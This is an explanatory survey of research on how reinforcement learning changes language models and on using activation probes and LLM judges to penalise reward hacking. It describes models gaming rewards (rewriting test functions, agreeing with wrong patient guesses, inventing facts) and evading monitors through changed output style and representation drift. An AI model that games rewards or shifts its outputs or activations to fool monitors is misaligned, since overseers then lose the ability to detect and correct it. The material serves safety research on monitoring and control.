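Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's output probabilities nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on math. It measured the change at each token with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of 0.69 nats. The change was close to zero at over 83% of positions for DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at over 98% for the more conservative SimpleRL.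 Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The team tested whether the remaining positions mattered by letting one model write and substituting the other model's token wherever the two models' probabilities differed enough. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a math contest.

| Trained version | Model that wrote most tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
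|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounted for essentially all of the improvement. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the original's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar concentration on math problems, where 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change in log-probability.

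The changes to the weights are concentrated too. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each original weight matrix from its trained version and kept only the strongest direction of the difference. Rescaled to the size of the full update, this part recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, did not show this pattern.

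This is one direction per matrix, not one for the whole model. The rescaling also matters, because in a DAPO run the strongest direction originally made up only about 19% of the update's size. Even so, the result fits the finding that training just 13 numbers can improve a model's math.

The outputs gave little sign of the change. Cai and colleagues found that the original model's perplexity on the trained models' reasoning was about the same as on its own. Yet the original model came close to the fully trained model's performance when given just the first 20 tokens written by a model with the one-direction update.

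All of these studies measured improvements in reasoning, and none tested whether harmful habits are equally concentrated. But Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions closest to the original model in KL divergence. Engineers should therefore expect a low KL divergence after such training, and they can infer little from it about whether the model learned something good or bad.

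### Alternatives to the average

Engineers could record the largest log-ratio among the sampled responses. For the harmful response above, it would be 16.1, compared with an average of 0.15. But they have to sample that response first, and they will usually miss one that appears once in a million samples. The largest value also grows with the number and length of the responses checked, so a band tight enough to be useful may cause many false alarms.

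Measuring the divergence at every token shows where the model's decisions changed. It requires both models' probabilities over the vocabulary at each position, which take more memory than two log-probabilities per token. Interpreting the results is the bigger difficulty, because successful training also changes a few tokens a lot. A person or another model has to read the passages with high divergence to judge whether the change is good.

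A different penalty can make rare changes expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

It penalizes large log-ratios exponentially, while KL divergence penalizes them only linearly. For the one-in-a-billion response, it is about 100,000. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, it rises from $10^5$ to $10^{15}$ as KL divergence falls. They also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If proxy and true reward have correlation $r$ under the original model, and gains are in standard deviations, then

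$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In their RLHF test, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.9, slightly above the 16.8 for KL, and its results varied less between runs. The chi-squared penalty would also discourage a useful response that the original model almost never gave. For tasks with many steps, the bound applies to the situations the model reaches as well as its actions, and estimating that divergence requires training an additional network.

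To catch changes confined to rare contexts, engineers can compute a separate average for each kind of prompt. This would reveal the 20.7 nats hidden in an overall average of 0.002, but only if someone has thought of the right category and collected enough prompts for it. More categories also mean more false alarms. With 1,000 categories and a 1% false alarm rate for each, about ten would raise an alarm on a healthy model.

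Developers can also bound the reward, which rules out the heavy-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback for an agent that trades stocks, where enormous gains and losses are rare but do happen. If developers clip the reward for them, the agent has no reason to take them into account.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the original model in the penalty with a more cautious one. A model that imitates people gives some probability to simple patterns that people would never produce, such as a teacher who stays silent, because its data can't rule them out. The cautious model considers many plausible models of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the agent diverges only slightly from the cautious model, it diverges no more than that from the people being imitated, provided that the true model of those people is among the candidates.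 The cautious probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent must ask a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this method well for a large language model.

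## Activation probes used as training signals

Researchers choose a probe's score, unlike a norm, for its link to a particular behavior. If training lowers the score of a probe that detects cheating well, the model may be cheating less, or it may be cheating as often as before with activations that score lower.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites several studies designed to test evasion, which found that optimization can make activation monitors miss the behavior they are meant to catch. Other researchers have used probes to improve a model, and their results differ on how well the probe works afterwards.

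### How a probe's score enters training

A developer can add a probe's score to the reward, subtract it from the reward, or use it to filter out flagged responses. In preference training, the developer can use the score to choose which of two responses counts as better. The score can also go directly into the loss, so that gradients flow through the probe into the activations.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two effects of a change in the weights. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of a response $y$ and $s(y)$ for the probe's score on the activations that $y$ produces. The gradient of the average score is

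$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \mathbb{E}[\,s(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla s(y)\,]$$

The gradient of the expected probe score has two terms. The first changes which responses the model writes, and the second changes the score the probe gives to the same text. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term because it treats each response's score as a constant when computing gradients. Letting gradients flow through the probe adds the second term, so training can directly lower the score without changing the output.

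Developers also choose whether the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model or from the model being trained. With a frozen copy, the score depends only on the text, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect it directly. If the probe reads the model being trained, every update can shift the activations it scores, even when no gradient flows through the probe.

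### Two reasons for a falling score

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measure these effects separately. In semantic evasion, the model writes bad responses of a kind that the probe would have missed before training. In representation evasion, the activations change. Wong and colleagues track this through representation drift, the difference between the probe's scores on the same text:

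$$\text{drift} = s_{\text{trained}}(y) - s_{\text{original}}(y)$$

Suppose a probe raises an alarm at scores above 0.48, and a model's cheating responses initially score 0.85. After training, the model cheats in a different style. The new responses score 0.60 on the original model's activations, so the change of style alone would still have raised the alarm, but they score 0.36 on the trained model's own activations. Of the total fall of 0.49, the change in the text accounts for 0.25 and drift in the model's activations for 0.24.

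Wong and colleagues consider drift the more worrying of the two because it could break other interpretability tools in ways that nobody would notice from the responses. To measure drift, engineers have to keep the original model and run it on the same text.

### Penalizing reward hacking in Qwen3-4B

Wong and colleagues built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack the reward without any prompting or preparation.

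| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Passing the tests | The model can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreeing with a physician's answer | Agreeing with the patient's wrong guess earns half the reward |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, accuracy and quality | The number of facts counts double, so inventing facts pays |

They trained with GRPO for 400 steps (200 for the biographies), using 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step. Each setup had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. The model answered without writing out its reasoning. On the coding task, a run counted as hacking if responses that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct responses fell below half of the original model's.

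The probe was a small neural network that combined information from all the tokens of a response, so it was more flexible than a linear probe. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues fitted it to examples of deception unrelated to coding. It read activations from layer 22 of 36 in the model being trained. A flagged response lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned.

Most runs still hacked the reward, and on average the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model. In all the probe-penalty runs, semantic evasion came first. Drift began only after hacking had become dominant, and it averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). A team that examined only the finished models would have found the drift but could easily have missed that the hacking began before it.

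The drift was mostly confined to the monitored layer. Probes fitted to the same data showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9 and slightly higher scores at layers 27 and 35. A second probe at a distant layer might therefore have kept working as a check, as long as its score was not used in the reward.

The penalty was a plain number, with no gradient through the probe. Wong and colleagues note that the resulting drift contradicts earlier work, in which ordinary reward penalties were not enough to cause it. It isn't clear how the penalty shifts the activations, because ordinary reinforcement learning favors texts with low probe scores but doesn't directly lower the score of any fixed text.

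### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

To find out whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors. They started with the true label of each response (hacking or not) and flipped some labels at random to reach an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. A model can't learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the trained models performed at least as well.

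Part of the explanation is the expected reward for hacking. A response gets 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests, and it loses 3 if the monitor flags it. A hack therefore averages 3.5 points minus 3 times the chance of being caught. When hacking increased sharply, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt averaged $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 = 1.55$ points minus 3 times the false alarm rate. Wong and colleagues give the resulting values for the 90% monitor. The other rows use the same formula with the real monitors' detection rates before training.

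| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged | Value of hacking | Value of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language model as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many hacks that hacking increased the model's average reward from the start of training. A probe this weak would probably have failed even if the model had never learned to evade it, so its failure doesn't show that a model can learn to evade a good probe.

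Evasion must also be part of the explanation, because by this arithmetic the judge should have worked better than the simulated 70% monitor, and it did not. The table uses detection rates from before training, but a real monitor's rate falls during training, unlike that of a simulated monitor whose errors are random. Accuracy before training is an average over the responses researchers have collected, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the model toward whichever responses score well. If a monitor misses a kind of hack that is rare in the test data, training can make that kind common.

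Wong and colleagues' tests with language models as judges provide more direct evidence. Two of the judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, had almost the same accuracy before training (85.2% and 85.7%), but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy as training went on.

Keeping a second monitor out of training helped only somewhat. In three runs where Qwen3 235B supplied the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, because the responses had become harder to recognize as hacks.

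### A probe fitted to the model's own hacks

Wong and colleagues also let the model hack freely in three runs, then fitted a new probe to its responses. This probe separated hacks from honest responses with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe.

When Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs with a penalty from the new probe, hacking did not take hold and the drift was 0.00. On seven new seeds the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the weaker probe. They conclude that a probe has to match a run very closely to prevent evasion completely. Three runs are weak evidence for this, and some of the problems used to fit the probe also appeared in training. The method is impractical in any case, because a developer would have to complete an unmonitored run and then repeat it.

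The new seeds show that a model can drift away from a probe even when it isn't hacking. In one run with the original deception probe, the threshold was so low that the probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them honest. The model never learned to hack, but the penalty kept favoring responses with lower probe scores. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and the drift had reached −0.2.

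This made the probe more accurate on the training responses, because it no longer flagged honest code as hacking. Wong and colleagues then tested it on hacks saved from other runs, and it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. A dashboard would have shown no hacking and an alarm rate falling steadily toward zero, both of which look healthy, while the probe was losing almost half of its ability to detect hacks. Only one run followed this pattern in full, but it is a strong reason to test a probe on saved examples of bad behavior throughout training.

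### The trade-off between suppressing hacking and teaching evasion

A weak penalty doesn't stop hacking, but a stronger one increases the reward the model can gain by changing its probe score. Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's strength as its average size divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking began. They varied the penalty's threshold and weight, and whether it was all-or-nothing or proportional to the score.

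Stronger penalties were associated with fewer runs that hacked or collapsed ($r = -0.65$) and with more negative drift ($r = -0.24$). The correlation with drift is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation between runs. Light penalties did not reduce hacking, despite the occasional loss they caused.

The strongest penalties caused a different failure, in which the model avoided the penalty by giving responses that made no real attempt at the problem. This collapse occurred in 40% of runs with a proportional penalty at twice the usual weight. At that weight, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution, and little besides the penalty guided training. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed under a probe penalty.

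Dropping flagged responses eliminated the drift. The probe and its layer were unchanged, so ordinary training on this task can't explain the drift under penalties. A dropped response affects the update only through the KL penalty, so training never pushes the model away from what the probe flagged. But hacks that the probe missed stayed in the data and earned full reward, and some runs still learned to hack through semantic evasion.

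When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to filter out every hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test function and also failed the real tests. Responses that replaced the function but still solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward, so training reinforced replacing it. A penalty would have made the model less likely to write the flagged hacks. With the filter, their probability depended on what the model learned from the other responses.

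One way to avoid the trade-off is to make hacking less attractive. On easier problems, where honest attempts succeed more often, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the standard set.

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined a filter with easier problems and a lower threshold. On the medical questions, this cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points relative to unmonitored training, to about the same level as without a loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. But the probe was imprecise. In tests before training, it flagged 48% of honest responses at the threshold they chose.

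On the biographies, hacking fell by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in advance tests but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rose sharply. A stronger judge with a lower threshold cut hacking by 86 points. Across all the tasks, no method removed hacking completely without some loss of performance.

All of these results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model and loopholes the researchers knew about. Real training runs contain loopholes nobody has found, so a team could not count the hacks its monitor misses.

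### Letting a probe choose between responses

Wehner and Fritz got a much more reassuring result on toxic language. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from an online forum. Their probes were linear classifiers on the average activation at one layer, each fitted to 500 responses that a separate text classifier had labeled.

For each of 10,000 comments, the original model wrote five responses. The one with the lowest probe score became the preferred response $y^+$ and the one with the highest became the rejected response $y^-$. Wehner and Fritz then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

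$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_0$ is again the original model. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with pairs chosen by the text classifier.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves and added the probe's score to the loss, backpropagating through the probe. They evaluated three sets of probes: those used in training, held-out probes fitted to other data before training, and probes retrained afterwards on the new activations.

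| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

The original model gave toxic responses to about 23% of the comments. Using a probe to choose pairs reduced this rate almost as much as using the classifier, and toxicity stayed easier to detect afterwards. With the probe in the loss, toxicity was only slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The probe used in training lost some accuracy, but a retrained probe recovered it.

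Wehner and Fritz hypothesize that DPO with a probe encourages the model to keep toxicity readable in its activations, because the model must distinguish preferred from rejected responses by a property the probe detects, whereas a classifier that reads only text provides no such encouragement. Little in the loss directly supports this. The probe scored the original model's responses once, before training, and the loss then contains only the probabilities of fixed texts. It therefore doesn't reward the trained model for keeping its activations readable or for changing them, which may be enough to explain why the training probe kept working.

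It doesn't explain why detection got worse after training with the text classifier. One possible cause is that the same classifier supplied the labels for computing the AUC. If training taught the model to write toxic responses that the classifier misses, the evaluation would count them as clean, and a probe that correctly flagged them would get a lower AUC. The retrained probes may also have had too few toxic examples to learn from. If they were also trained on 500 responses, about 55 would have been toxic after classifier training, compared with about 115 before it.

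The experiment used one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three responses. They also couldn't tell whether the probe-trained model had stopped processing toxic content internally or only stopped writing it.

AUC can also stay high while an alarm with a fixed threshold fails. Suppose two toxic responses score 0.8 and 0.7, two clean ones score 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If training halves every score, the AUC is still 1 because the order hasn't changed, but no response reaches the threshold. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in fine-tuning, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Representation drift measures this kind of shift, which doesn't affect AUC, so a drift of −0.24 in one study and an AUC of 0.977 in another don't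 necessarily conflict.

### Checking whether the information is still there

When a probe stops working, the information it read may have disappeared or may only have moved. Fel and colleagues propose checking this in five steps, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Try another layer of the same model.
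5. Have a separate model read the input or the output.

Editing activations at one layer may not remove information from a model, as an experiment on an image classifier shows. Fel and colleagues applied a procedure at one layer that gives photographs with land and water backgrounds the same average activation. Linear probes for the background then scored close to chance, with an AUC of 0.44 for the original probe and 0.59 for a new one. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

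Most of their results are milder. They trained the language model OLMo 3 7B on preference data that normally makes it more sycophantic, and penalized how much its preferences depended on a sycophancy direction in the activations. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still detected it perfectly.

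They also trained models with reinforcement learning, penalizing them with the score from a probe for reward hacking. The penalty suppressed hacking and preserved honest performance. When gradients flowed through the probe, hacking stayed low but the original probe became much less accurate. Refitting the probe restored detection. Across their experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score.

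Wong and colleagues found substantial drift without any such gradient. Part of the disagreement may come from how drift was measured, since a probe can still rank responses correctly after its scores have shifted. The deception probe also detected coding hacks poorly from the start, so the model could reduce its penalties by moving away from signals that had little to do with hacking.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

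In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe marks factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes grade the retraction or correction, and the reward is that grade multiplied by ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.

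All the reward probes run on activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the paper, puts the cost of about 360 training steps at $2,500. Rewards from a language model with web search would have used up that budget in three to five steps.

False claims fell by 58%, but much of this came from running the probes alongside the trained model. Inserting corrections into the text kept later claims from building on earlier errors, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points. The corrections themselves accounted for about 13, and the trained model made fewer false claims on its own, which accounted for 10. Inserting corrections into the original model's text, without any training, contributed 25 points.

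The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations. Goodfire takes this as a sign that changing behavior was far easier than changing representations. The experiment tests that only weakly, because the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. It does show that a probe can still work after hundreds of training steps when nothing rewards a change in the activations.

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can't gain from drift, but it can still exploit flaws in what the probe learned about text. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) show that this problem can be severe when the probe is the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on an arithmetic puzzle and fitted a linear probe that predicted correct solutions with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose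 the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

When they used the same probe as the reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. They read the scores from a copy of the model that they refreshed each round, so drift could have contributed, but they attribute most of the failure to style. Correct solutions in the original data tended to share a writing style, which the probe had partly learned to recognize. Training preserved that style while the arithmetic got worse.

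Two other designs stayed stable. In one, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the result of an exact check of the answer. In the other, training kept the four attempts out of every eight that the probe scored highest, and the exact check supplied the reward. Neither design improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less directly it drives the update. But both designs also used the exact check, which may have mattered more and is unavailable for most tasks where developers turn to probes.

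### What probes catch in models already in use

In September 2026, Goodfire described probes for detecting reward hacking. It used them on models that other companies had already trained and released, so the results are evidence of what probes can catch in use. Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its broad definition of reward hacking includes solutions copied from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as open manipulation of a grader.

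The researchers found the signal by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The texts that activated it most strongly were about gaming a metric or cheating, including passages unrelated to code. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed, and that they generalized well beyond the data used to fit them.

Goodfire, where Prasad, Fel and their colleagues also worked, has a commercial interest in these results because it sells monitoring tools. Its suggested uses for the probes include pausing a run when they detect a hack and repairing tasks that are impossible or have broken graders. Both let people act on the score without adding it to the reward. Goodfire describes preventing models from learning to hack as ongoing research.

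*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small test in which Qwen2.5-0.5B learned arithmetic from a checker with a planted bug. Linear probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output, such as searching for a telltale string. The model learned only the most obvious hacks, so the test couldn't show whether probes would outperform these checks on subtle ones.
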